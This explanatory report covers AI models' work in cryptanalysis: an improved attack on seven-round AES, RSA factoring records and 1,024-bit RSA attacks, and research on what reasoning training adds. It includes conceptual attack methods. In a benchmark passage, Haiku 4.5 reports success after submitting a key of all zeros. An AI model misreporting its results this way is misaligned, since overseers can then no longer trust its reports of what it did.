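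The formula also holds for ordinary numbers. Suppose a is 2 and the differences are 1, 2 and 4. The table side has 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the ciphertext side has 6, 4 and 3. In both lists, the first gap is twice the second. Stretching and shifting a list never changes the ratio of its gaps, so the attacker can compare ratios without knowing a.

In the AES attack, the order of the list on one side is unknown on the other, so a simple ratio is not enough. The attack needs a fingerprint, a short value computed from the list that stays the same when the list's values are reordered, stretched or shifted. In the final version, the attacker records which of the 256 possible bytes occur an odd number of times, then uses the list itself to choose a standard stretch and shift that brings both sides to the same pattern.

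The new fingerprint cuts the number of lists from 2⁹⁶ to 2⁸⁸, a factor of 256. But computing it naively takes so long that the whole attack would be slower than the one from 2013. The model found several shortcuts, such as trying guesses in an order that reuses most of the previous calculation.

### How much faster is it?

Nasr and Carlini estimate that the attack with the shortcuts takes between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴ encryptions, depending on how one counts. The old attack took 2⁹⁹, so the new one is about 200 to 800 times faster. The speedup can exceed 256 because the shortcuts save work that the old attack also required.

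Green doubted that a real implementation would keep so much of the gain. Nasr and Carlini had partly answered this by timing the main components of both attacks on the same machine. By that measure, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published. If the old attack also uses the new shortcuts, the advantage falls to about 115 times, which better reflects what the Möbius Bridge itself contributes.

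The attack is still impractical. It requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, and according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Cryptographers often judge such attacks by whichever is largest of data, time and memory. By that standard the main version is not an improvement, because data was already the largest. Nasr and Carlini therefore describe a second version that balances the three and lowers the largest from 2⁹⁹ to 2⁹⁶·³, a factor of about 6.5.

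### What the prompts supplied

At first the model gave up on attacking AES. Its early runs ended with messages that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. This was a sensible conclusion given the cipher's history.

A researcher told the model that models like it "need a good amount of prompting" because they assume the task is impossible. In response, the model rewrote the software that directed its agents so that they would look for truly new ideas, and made some progress on six rounds. The researcher then asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?" Over the next three days, the model received three more substantive messages telling it to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to find something worth publishing. It then came up with the Möbius Bridge and refined the attack over a few more days. Like the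 HAWK attack, this one cost about $100,000 in model usage.

The prompts contained no mathematics. They supplied the target, a standard for success and pressure to keep going. Without that pressure, the project would have ended with the first runs.

Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) describes what the agent had to work with when it came up with the idea. Its brief asked for a new family of attacks on six rounds of AES, one as original as differential cryptanalysis was in 1990. The agent had 24 hours, 30 processor cores, several research papers, a table of the best known attacks, and seven proven facts about AES from earlier agents. Those agents had already tried about 200 variants of known attacks without beating the record. The model itself rewrote this document for clarity, so it is a better record of what the agent did than of how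 it reasoned.

The brief excluded five existing families of attack as starting points, including attacks that use large precomputed tables. The model's idea became an improvement to one of these table-based attacks, not the new family that the brief required. However, searching for a new family led the model to study the S-box's algebra, which earlier table-based attacks had not used in this way.

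### How new was the idea for AES?

Most of the attack comes from the 2013 attack. The new fingerprint eliminates a byte on the ciphertext side, much as the unordered list of 2010 eliminated one on the plaintext side. Anyone who read the 2010 paper could have asked whether a second byte could be eliminated the same way, and mathematicians had long known how to find quantities that stay the same when numbers are stretched and shifted.

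Human researchers had a very similar idea at almost the same time. On 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, the academic cryptographers Bao, Guo and two colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* to an online archive. The paper improves the same 2013 attack using the cross-ratio, a classical quantity that Möbius functions leave unchanged. It also contains two other techniques and new results on three and four rounds, so the researchers are very unlikely to have started it after reading the announcement.

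The coincidence shows that specialists could reach the idea without a model like Mythos Preview. But Bao and colleagues also write that nobody had examined using these properties for such attacks, which they find surprising. The model therefore did not copy a known trick, and its finding was good enough for experts to publish.

The attack falls between an adapted template and a recombination. The model changed one step of an existing attack, but the change relied on algebra new to attacks of this kind. Green considers the AES result much less interesting than the one on HAWK. Green is right about the consequences, since HAWK lost its chance of becoming a standard and AES is as safe as before, but the two results differ much less in originality.

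### Is this the work of a top expert?

Anthropic concludes that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". That claim is well supported if it means that experts would have been glad to find these attacks. Specialists had tried to break HAWK for years, and nobody had reduced the running time of the 2013 attack on reduced AES while using the same amount of data.

Besides finding the missing step, however, experts choose problems and know whose ideas they are using. Here, Anthropic's staff chose the targets and steered the model back to AES when it began to move away. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for helping them credit parts of the attack properly, and note that AI-assisted work makes giving proper credit harder. Ducas says that AI has not yet inherited the research culture of carefully classifying, comparing and unifying results.

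Anthropic also selected these two attacks as the strongest it had found. It has not said how many targets the model attacked without success, so the two results don't show how often the model produces attacks this strong. The $100,000 per attack covers model usage but not the researchers' time, which was the larger part of the effort for AES.

### Checking the two attacks

The HAWK attack is easy to check, because anyone with a large server can run it on a new HAWK-256 key. Ivezic reports that Daniel Apon, a cryptographer who takes part in NIST's public discussions, replied within hours that the result checked out for him. Estimates of the amount of computation needed to attack HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 depend on a proof, but a working attack on the small version makes a serious error in the method unlikely.

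Nobody can check an attack that takes 2⁸⁹ operations by running it. The model produced the core idea in tens of hours, but Nasr and Carlini, who describe themselves as non-experts in cryptography, needed several hundred hours over nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

They tested the attack in pieces. On a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, the complete attack recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES it recovered 50 out of 50, but they gave the program the one table entry it needed and a suitable pair of texts, both of which a real attacker would need enormous effort to find. They also tried all 2³² values of four key bytes, and only the correct value produced a matching fingerprint.

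A machine-checked proof shows that complete fingerprints of random lists almost never collide. It does not establish the attack's rate of false matches, because the attack stores only the first 13 bytes of each fingerprint and the lists produced by wrong guesses are not exactly random. Nasr and Carlini rely on measurements for that rate. Several researchers behind the 2010 and 2013 attacks commented on an early draft, and Bao and colleagues' paper is further evidence that the approach is sound.

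People also make mistakes with attacks they can't run. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (2026), Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues described an algorithm that would have broken HAWK completely if four unproven assumptions were true. On 30 June that year, four weeks before Anthropic's announcement, they conceded that a key assumption was not sufficient.

Like the attack on HAWK, the attacks on LEA and Serpent can be run. Anthropic promised to publish their details after more investigation, but no paper on either seems to have appeared.

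Cryptographers expect many more claims of this kind. Apon has called for a common standard for judging them, because human reviewers will not be able to keep up. Markku-Juhani Saarinen described the leap in AI's abilities as sudden in the talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Saarinen wants every AI-assisted attack to come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. The HAWK attack meets this requirement with its recovered keys. The AES attack meets it by working on the miniature cipher, though someone still has to argue that what works with a 24-bit key also works with a 128-bit key.

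## Have models found anything new about RSA itself?

Models have made old RSA keys easier to attack and have proved new theorems about factoring, but nobody has published an AI-found attack that threatens a well-made 2,048-bit key. The practical results are two factoring records and two improvements to attacks on 1,024-bit keys.

### How the number field sieve factors a number

Both records used the number field sieve, the fastest known way to factor large numbers without a quantum computer. Like Fermat's method, it looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. Fermat's method needs a single number a² − N that is a square, while a sieve multiplies several non-square numbers together to make a square.

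For N = 1649, the first three values are 41² − 1649 = 32, 42² − 1649 = 115 and 43² − 1649 = 200. None is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. The product 41 × 43 is 1763, which leaves a remainder of 114, so 1649 divides 114² − 80² = 34 × 194. The gcd of 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97. Fermat's method would not have found these factors until it reached 57².

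On a large number, this takes three stages. The first collects relations, which here are values with only small prime factors, such as 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5². The second finds a set of relations whose product is a square, so every prime in it has an even exponent. Writing each relation as a row of 0s and 1s that marks its odd exponents turns this into a huge system of linear equations modulo 2. The third takes the square roots and computes the gcd.

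For a modulus with hundreds of digits, a² − N is so large that it almost never splits into small primes. The number field sieve works partly in a number field, an extension of ordinary arithmetic similar to the Gaussian integers. Each relation then requires two numbers to split, but they are so much smaller that both split far more often than a² − N does.

Finding relations takes most of the time. Academics factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, in 2020, and *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) gives 2,450 core-years for the relations and 250 for the linear system. A core-year is one processor core working for a year.

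### Two records in 16 days

The 829-bit record stood for six years. Then Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on 19 September.

| Number | Bits | Date | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |

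A GPU is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, and AI companies own many of them. The last two figures come from *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records. It also lists a third number from 2026, the 895-bit RSA-270, which Lu factored in November.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. None of the textbook attacks would have found them. Fermat's method, which is fast when the primes are very close, would need about 10¹³⁰ steps even though these differ by less than 2%.

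Claude adapted CADO-NFS, the free program behind the 2020 record, to run on GPUs. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a summary of Weis's account, Claude also managed the computation. The computation ran for ten days as low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs when Anthropic's regular work left them idle.

It is less clear how much AI contributed to the 862-bit record. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, but noted conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Later accounts, including kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credit AI agents with helping.

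Neither record involved a new algorithm, and Weis says that the work did not make the number field sieve meaningfully faster. The amounts of computation fit this. Buhler, Lenstra and Pomerance, in *Factoring integers with the number field sieve*, estimate the number of operations as

exp((c + o(1)) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)), with c = (64/9)^(1/3) ≈ 1.923,

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks towards zero as N grows. By this formula, 896 bits take about 2.6 times as much work as 862 bits. The actual computation grew by a factor of 2.2. The GPUs may have differed, but the figures are what one would expect from two runs of the same algorithm.

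Using GPUs was not new either. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* reported moving part of the search for relations to a GPU when the record was still 768 bits. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs the quadratic sieve, an older relative of the number field sieve, entirely on GPUs and has factored numbers of up to 512 bits.

On the scale of novelty, the records are a template with new numbers. The difficulty was in execution, which had stopped many models from breaking schemes in CryptanalysisBench. Adapting a large program and keeping it running on thousands of GPUs is impressive engineering, but it doesn't require a new idea about factoring. The mathematician Brian Lawrence found a similar division when he used OpenAI's coding agent Codex on the quadratic sieve. In *quadratic sieve*, he calls Codex "a terrific coder" that could do every step of the calculation but not the full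 analysis on its own.

Better engineering can still make old keys unsafe. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or about 900 GPU-years. That is a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs. A 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years.

### DeepMind's attacks on 1,024-bit keys

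In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two results on 1,024-bit RSA, which some old devices still use. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers made it cheaper to forge signatures and found a cheaper way to factor keys. The news site Digg describes the first as a way around older protections on signatures and the second as a result about factoring keys in bulk.

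Forgeries that need many genuine signatures usually exploit the fact that multiplying two plain RSA signatures gives a valid signature on the product of their messages. With the 1978 key, where N = 2773 and d = 157, the signature on 2 is 1037 and the signature on 3 is 441. Their product leaves a remainder of 2545 when divided by 2773, and that remainder is a valid signature on 6. An attacker who collects signatures on numbers with small prime factors can combine them to sign other such numbers.

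Padding makes this harder because padded messages are long numbers that rarely split into small primes. But padding doesn't always prevent it, and cryptographers have been attacking weak padding formats this way since the 1980s. The search for numbers with small factors is also the first stage of a sieve, so advances in factoring can help forgers too.

DeepMind's attack still needs four billion queries to forge a single signature, according to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). A device that signs 1,000 messages a second would take about 46 days to answer them. The owner could prevent the attack by limiting the number of signatures or replacing the key.

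Other work had already made forgery look more feasible. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a September 2026 attack on RSA without padding that governments might be able to carry out. The attack could affect privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare, though it is not yet very practical.

Researchers have also studied how to factor many keys at once. The batch gcd method works only on keys that share primes. For properly generated keys, Coppersmith showed in 1993 that someone who factors many numbers of similar size with the number field sieve can reuse part of the search for relations. The first key still takes a lot of computation, but each later one takes less. This matters to an attacker who has recorded traffic protected by thousands of old keys.

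Antipov also reports that DeepMind cut computing costs by a factor of 3.5, which removes fewer than two bits of security. That could save an attacker a lot of money on a 1,024-bit key, which is already nearly within reach, but it makes no practical difference to a 2,048-bit key. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that DeepMind itself says keys of 2,048 bits or more remain safe.

Both results improve attacks whose general form cryptographers already knew, so they are probably adapted templates or recombinations. They are also weaker evidence of independent skill than the attack on HAWK, because cryptographers guided DeepMind's agents, while the HAWK project had no guidance from a lattice expert.

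### New theorems about the cost of factoring

AI has improved what mathematicians can prove about factoring, which is different from what attackers can do. *A New Provable Factoring Algorithm* (2014) explains that people who want to break codes use the methods that are fastest in practice, even though their running-time estimates rest on unproved assumptions. Buhler and colleagues' formula is one of these estimates.

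The gap between estimates and proofs was wide. *A rigorous time bound for factoring integers* (1992) proved a limit of the same general form, but with the power 1/2 instead of 1/3, so it grows much faster. In November 2026, Google Research released a proof that reaches the power 1/3. Cogentic, a group of agents running Gemini 4, produced it without help from human mathematicians, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. Cogentic's algorithm makes random choices that affect its running time but never lead to a wrong answer. Such methods are called Las Vegas algorithms, as Cook (2026) explains in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*.

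The constant is 105 in the new limit and 1.923 in the practical estimate. Without the o(1) terms, the estimate for a 2,048-bit number is about 2¹¹⁷ operations, while the proven limit is about 2⁶⁴⁰⁰. Trying every possible factor takes at most 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. The proven limit improves on this only for numbers longer than about 45,000 bits, so it doesn't help an attacker.

A second line of work concerns deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices. *An exponent one-fifth algorithm for deterministic integer factorisation* (Harvey, 2021) gives an algorithm proven to factor a number N in about N^(1/5) steps, or 2⁴¹⁰ for a 2,048-bit number. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, with Isaac Rudich, October 2026) replaces 1/5 with an exponent that shrinks towards zero as N grows.

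Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the ideas and the 35,000-line proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. The two researchers wrote and audited the 13-line statement of the theorem, but did not read the proof.

The algorithm counts the divisors of N that start with given binary digits, which is enough to find a factor one digit at a time. For example, the factor 47 of 2773 is 101111 in binary. Exactly one six-digit divisor of 2773 starts with 10, and none starts with 100, so the third digit of that divisor must be 1. Further counts give the remaining digits.

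Counting divisors this way is normally as hard as factoring. Rousseau and Rudich used a counting method from proofs posted less than a day earlier, one of them by Anthropic. Those proofs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The counting method comes closer to a new principle than anything else in AI's work on RSA, because other researchers immediately applied it to a different problem.

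By the theorem, for every whole number k, factoring an n-bit number takes at most C_k × 2^(n/k) steps, where C_k is a constant that depends on k. For n = 2048 and k = 64, 2^(n/k) is only 2³², about four billion. But the theorem is not an attack, because it doesn't limit the size of C₆₄, which could be so large that no computer would ever finish.

### Rumours of a break

A polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits, would be a much greater threat. In late November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said, citing several sources, that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found one. He soon qualified the remark, and The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies Google's papers as a likely source of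 the rumours. It quotes the technology chief of Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, who pointed out that the papers contain no faster attack.

*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims of a break of 2,048-bit RSA. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that, as of 5 December, no company had announced such a break and nobody had shown one. A panel of cryptographers that assesses such discoveries published a statement on Anthropic's work, but it concerned lattice cryptography.

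### The limits of Wiener's and Coppersmith's attacks

AI models do not seem to have improved the limits of the textbook attacks. Boneh and Durfee's limit is still N^0.292, and Coppersmith's limit for equations with one unknown is still N^(1/δ).

Research on weak keys continues, though. *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* extends the hyperbolic sieve, a technique for deterministic factoring, to φ(N) and d. The sieve uses the remainder of N after division by a small prime to rule out values of p + q. For example, 2773 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so its two factors must both leave 1 or both leave 2, and their sum cannot be a multiple of 3. Dividing 2773 by 5 leaves 3, so the sum must leave 1 or 4 when divided by 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, p + q can therefore have only four of the 15 possible remainders after division by 15.

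These limits would make a good test for models, because human specialists have worked on them for more than 25 years and anyone could check an improvement by using it to recover a secret exponent that existing attacks can't. But without a record of which models have tried and for how long, we can't infer much about what they can do from the lack of a published improvement.

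## What has training for reasoning added: new methods or better use of known ones?

There are at least four possible explanations for rising scores on cryptanalysis tests. Newer models may remember more published attacks. They may be better at turning an attack they have identified into working code. They may search longer and try more approaches before giving up. Or they may have ideas that older models could not have reached. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each leads to different predictions.

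| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| More remembered attacks | Gains on schemes with published attacks and few gains elsewhere | Older models catch up once they have the papers |
| Better execution | Gains where older models named the right attack but could not build it | Logs in which old and new models reach the same diagnosis and only the new one finishes the code |
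| Longer and wider search | Scores that keep rising with time and number of attempts | An older model matches a newer one when it gets enough attempts |
| New ideas | Gains on targets where every known method fails | A step that is missing from the literature and that older models never reach, however often they try |

### Eight Claude models on the same 49 schemes

Fluri and colleagues ran eight Claude models on the 49 schemes with practical published attacks:

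| Model | Schemes broken (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 34 |
| Opus 4.7 | 34 |
| Opus 4.8 | 36 |
| Sonnet 5 | 37 |
| Mythos 5 | 42 |

Most of the progress from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5 was in attacking the schemes themselves. Sonnet 4.5 broke about 5 schemes by exploiting a flaw in the design, which was just over half of its wins. Mythos 5 broke about 33 this way, about four-fifths of its wins. Wins through bugs in the reference code rose only from about 4 to 9.

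Sonnet 4.5 already had a good deal of cryptanalytic knowledge. It repeatedly identified the intended attack and the exact weakness but could not write the code. On BIG QUAKE, it worked out how to exploit the repeating structure of the scheme's error-correcting code and correctly rejected general decoding methods as too slow. In such cases it submitted a placeholder or a brute-force search that could never finish. Haiku 4.5 failed earlier. It often chose the hardest security game available, ignored the source code, and reported success after submitting a key of all zeros or something similar.

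These logs are evidence that the gains come more from carrying out attacks better than from remembering more of them. So is the finding that Mythos 5 gained more from extra time than from reading the papers. Even Mythos 5 still has trouble turning a break into a working submission. It failed on 386 tasks with both the two-hour and the 16-hour limit, and in a meaningful fraction of them it had found a real break, such as a confirmed collision or a recovered key.

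Newer models sometimes failed to break schemes that older ones had broken. Opus 4.8 failed on three schemes that Opus 4.7 had broken, because it attempted a harder attack than necessary. Sonnet 5 failed on AIMer and Round2, which Sonnet 4.6 had broken. One of the older models must also have broken Compact-LWE, since SIKE and WalnutDSA were the only schemes that none of the eight models broke. With two attempts per scheme, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

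The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training for reasoning. The models probably also differ in size and training data, and the test did not include a version of any model without its reinforcement learning. Smaller experiments can isolate the effect, because researchers can test one model before and after training.

### Training on generated challenges

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, made such a comparison with Random-Crypto, a program that generates challenges from 50 families. These include many classical ciphers and simple encodings, as well as weak RSA keys, reused signature randomness and predictable random number generators. Each challenge has new parameters and a new flag. In the shared-prime family, for instance, the numbers differ in each challenge, but computing a gcd always breaks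 the keys.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for about 250 steps. The model made eight attempts at each challenge, with up to four calls to Python per attempt. Training made higher-scoring attempts more likely. A correct flag earned 1 point, code that ran without errors 0.5, a valid request to run code 0.2 and a correctly formatted answer 0.1.

The share of test challenges that the model solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) rose from 0.35 to 0.88 after training, according to the paper's introduction. The results tables imply a starting score of only 0.10, but that figure covers all 50 test challenges, while the text describes the scores after training as results on the easy ones, so 0.35 may be the fairer baseline. The trained model was also unreliable, solving only 24% of the challenges in a majority of its eight attempts.

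Much of the improvement came from better use of tools. At first the model often wrote correct code but made up a flag in the same message, without waiting for the code to run. Within the first 50 training steps, it learned to format its answers properly, and more of its code ran without errors. The share of attempts that found the flag rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run.

This kind of training rewards using templates. Every challenge in a family has the same weakness, so the quickest way to earn points is to recognise the family and run its standard procedure. An original attack earns no more points than a textbook one. The test challenges came from the same 50 families as the training challenges, so even a perfect score would only show that the model could apply templates to new numbers.

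Results on other tests were weaker. On picoCTF, which covers many kinds of hacking, the best trained versions reached a pass@8 of 0.18. The version trained without hints, which had been the most consistent on Random-Crypto, reached only 0.08, almost the same as before training. picoCTF is a harsh test because 95 of its 120 challenges come with files that the agent could not process efficiently.

This method also needs the model to succeed occasionally before it can improve. It compares the eight attempts with one another, so if all eight miss the flag, the model learns nothing from them about finding it. A model that solves a type of challenge 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is 0.8%. Muzsai and colleagues trained only on easy challenges because, on harder ones, the model rarely found a flag and ended up earning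 points just for formatting and running code.

### The case that training only sharpens

If training can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, it may never produce a new kind of solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They argued that a model that had learned new ways to reason should solve problems that it could not solve before in any reasonable number of attempts.

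The models trained for reasoning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the share of problems solved by a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when both had 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and for problems with images.

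A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves one of them 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves the easier one and has a 92% chance of solving the harder one, while the trained model can solve only the easier one.

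Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest elementary problems it had solved, and for 24 of them at least one solution used correct reasoning. In programming, where an answer must pass a series of tests, guessing hardly ever works. The researchers also examined the trained model's solutions to two competition problems and found that the base model was already likely to write similar solutions.

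Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. The distilled model in this study beat its base model at every number of attempts. So a small model can learn new ways to reason from a stronger model's solutions.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time and suggest that much larger training runs, or training in which a model acts and sees the results over many turns, might produce new abilities. The models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters and answered in a single response. The agents that attack real schemes work over many turns, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about them.

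Sharpening can also make a large difference. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes models' apparent new abilities to this effect, since more reliable steps let them complete long solutions that were practically out of reach.

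On this account, better execution of known methods can produce attacks that nobody has seen a model carry out. How many attempts are realistic also depends on the task. Sampling 1,000 answers to a school problem is easy, but few people could pay for 1,000 runs of a project like the attack on HAWK, which cost about $100,000.

### The case that training builds new procedures

Other experiments found problems that models could solve only after training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of synthetic problems, none of which the untrained model could solve, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved every test problem. The same paper describes an earlier project, ProRL, in which longer training extended what a model could do on puzzles with shapes made of letters, where the base model had done poorly.

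These results contradict the claim that the base model sets a fixed limit, but they do not show that training can teach a skill when the base model has none of its components. Several studies from 2026 examined that question using artificial tasks simple enough to track every step.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a small artificial grammar in which a model has to simplify expressions. The base model had learned the individual simplification steps and, weakly, some short chains of them. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning built complete procedures by combining these.

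*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on problems that apply three functions in a row. After reinforcement learning, the models were much better at applying each function separately and at combining functions in ways they had not seen. They improved more on unseen combinations than on familiar ones, which is hard to explain by better memorization.

Teaching can give a model reasoning patterns it lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the new patterns. Scores rose for both one attempt and 256 attempts. This fits the earlier finding on distillation, since the new patterns came from the teacher.

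The positive results have limits. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on combined tasks handled changes in problem structure well but improved only modestly on tasks that required skills missing from the training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can learn the intended strategy for its training tasks and still use a fragile alternative in another domain. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (February 2026) states that it is unclear to what extent models can learn completely new skills through such training, and the later studies do not settle the question.

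The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of known steps but has not clearly produced new basic steps. New combinations could still lead to important attacks in cryptanalysis. The attack on SIKE, for example, joined old tools in a new way. But it depended on seeing that a theorem from 1997 could test guesses about a secret walk, which is far harder than applying three functions in a row. The artificial tasks don't show how far models' ability to combine steps extends.

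### Testing three kinds of generalization

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. Exploratory problems require a familiar method on a harder case. Compositional problems require the model to combine two methods it has practised separately. Transformative problems look familiar, but the familiar method fails or takes far too long.

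One transformative problem is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. In training, the model practised on equations with fractional solutions, which it could find by listing the possible fractions and trying them. This equation has no such solution. But substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4,

which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, which gives x ≈ 0.196. Someone who keeps trying fractions will never find this.

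Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems for each setting. It improved a lot on harder versions of some familiar problems. Its accuracy on logic puzzles, which started at 30%, rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training difficulty and by 8 points on harder problems.

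The model rarely managed to combine methods. Training raised its score on one skill, counting shapes in rotated polygons, by nearly 70 points, but scores on problems that required combining two skills mostly rose by 6 points or less. Scores did not rise on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. The gains were larger when the two skills were closely related.

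Performance on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy cases that the old method could still solve. On one set of matrix problems, the model's success rate on the transformative versions fell by 30 points after training, from 70%, apparently because practice had strengthened the usual method at the expense of alternatives.

A model that has learned to compute the convergents of e/N may be less likely to work out why Wiener's attack uses N, which it needs to understand to adapt the attack to the RSA variant that replaces (p − 1)(q − 1) with (p² − 1)(q² − 1). In contest logs from 2025, models kept applying familiar attacks that did not fit the problem.

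OMEGA is weaker evidence about 2026 models. It used a small model, and training on a thousand problems that one method solves will almost certainly improve the model's use of that method. Developers of large models train on many kinds of problems, which gives the models more methods and more practice at choosing between them.

Sun and colleagues also tested the best models of early 2025 without further training, to see whether extra search helped. On one family of counting problems, allowing up to 32 attempts raised scores to nearly 100% at low difficulty, but the models still solved nothing at the highest level. Longer reasoning could also do harm. About 38% of the wrong answers at the lowest difficulty level came after the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. More search helps only if a model can identify its correct attempts, which it can often do in cryptanalysis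 by running the attack.

### A famous hypothesis refuted

The best evidence for new ideas comes from a problem in theoretical computer science that a model solved while working on cryptography. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Their security depends on how hard it is to find groups of points in a network whose connection weights add up to zero. The model instead found a faster algorithm for such problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports that the session produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input.

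The algorithm refuted two long-standing hypotheses. The first concerned the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, as 2, 5 and −7 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could improve on the exponent 2. The second was that no method could improve on the exponent 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical saving is negligible, since n² and n^1.9992 differ by a factor of only about 1.02 even for a list of a trillion numbers. But many arguments that other problems are hard depended on these hypotheses.

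Earlier researchers had shown that both problems can be turned into a single problem about matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The problem is to multiply two long, thin matrices but compute only chosen entries of the result. They offered this as evidence that the matrix problem was hard, but it also means that a fast method for the matrix problem gives fast methods for the other two.

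The model found such a method by changing a 1982 algorithm by Coppersmith, who later devised the lattice attack on RSA. Fast matrix multiplication repeatedly breaks a large product into smaller ones. Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying this to blocks of a large matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, saves more each time. Coppersmith's algorithm does something similar with an identity discovered by Arnold Schönhage, and it computes every entry of the product. The new method follows the same steps but skips the smaller products that don't contribute to any of the chosen entries.

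Skipping branches saves time only if the chosen entries share most of the branches they need. They do with Schönhage's identity, and proving this takes up most of the analysis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

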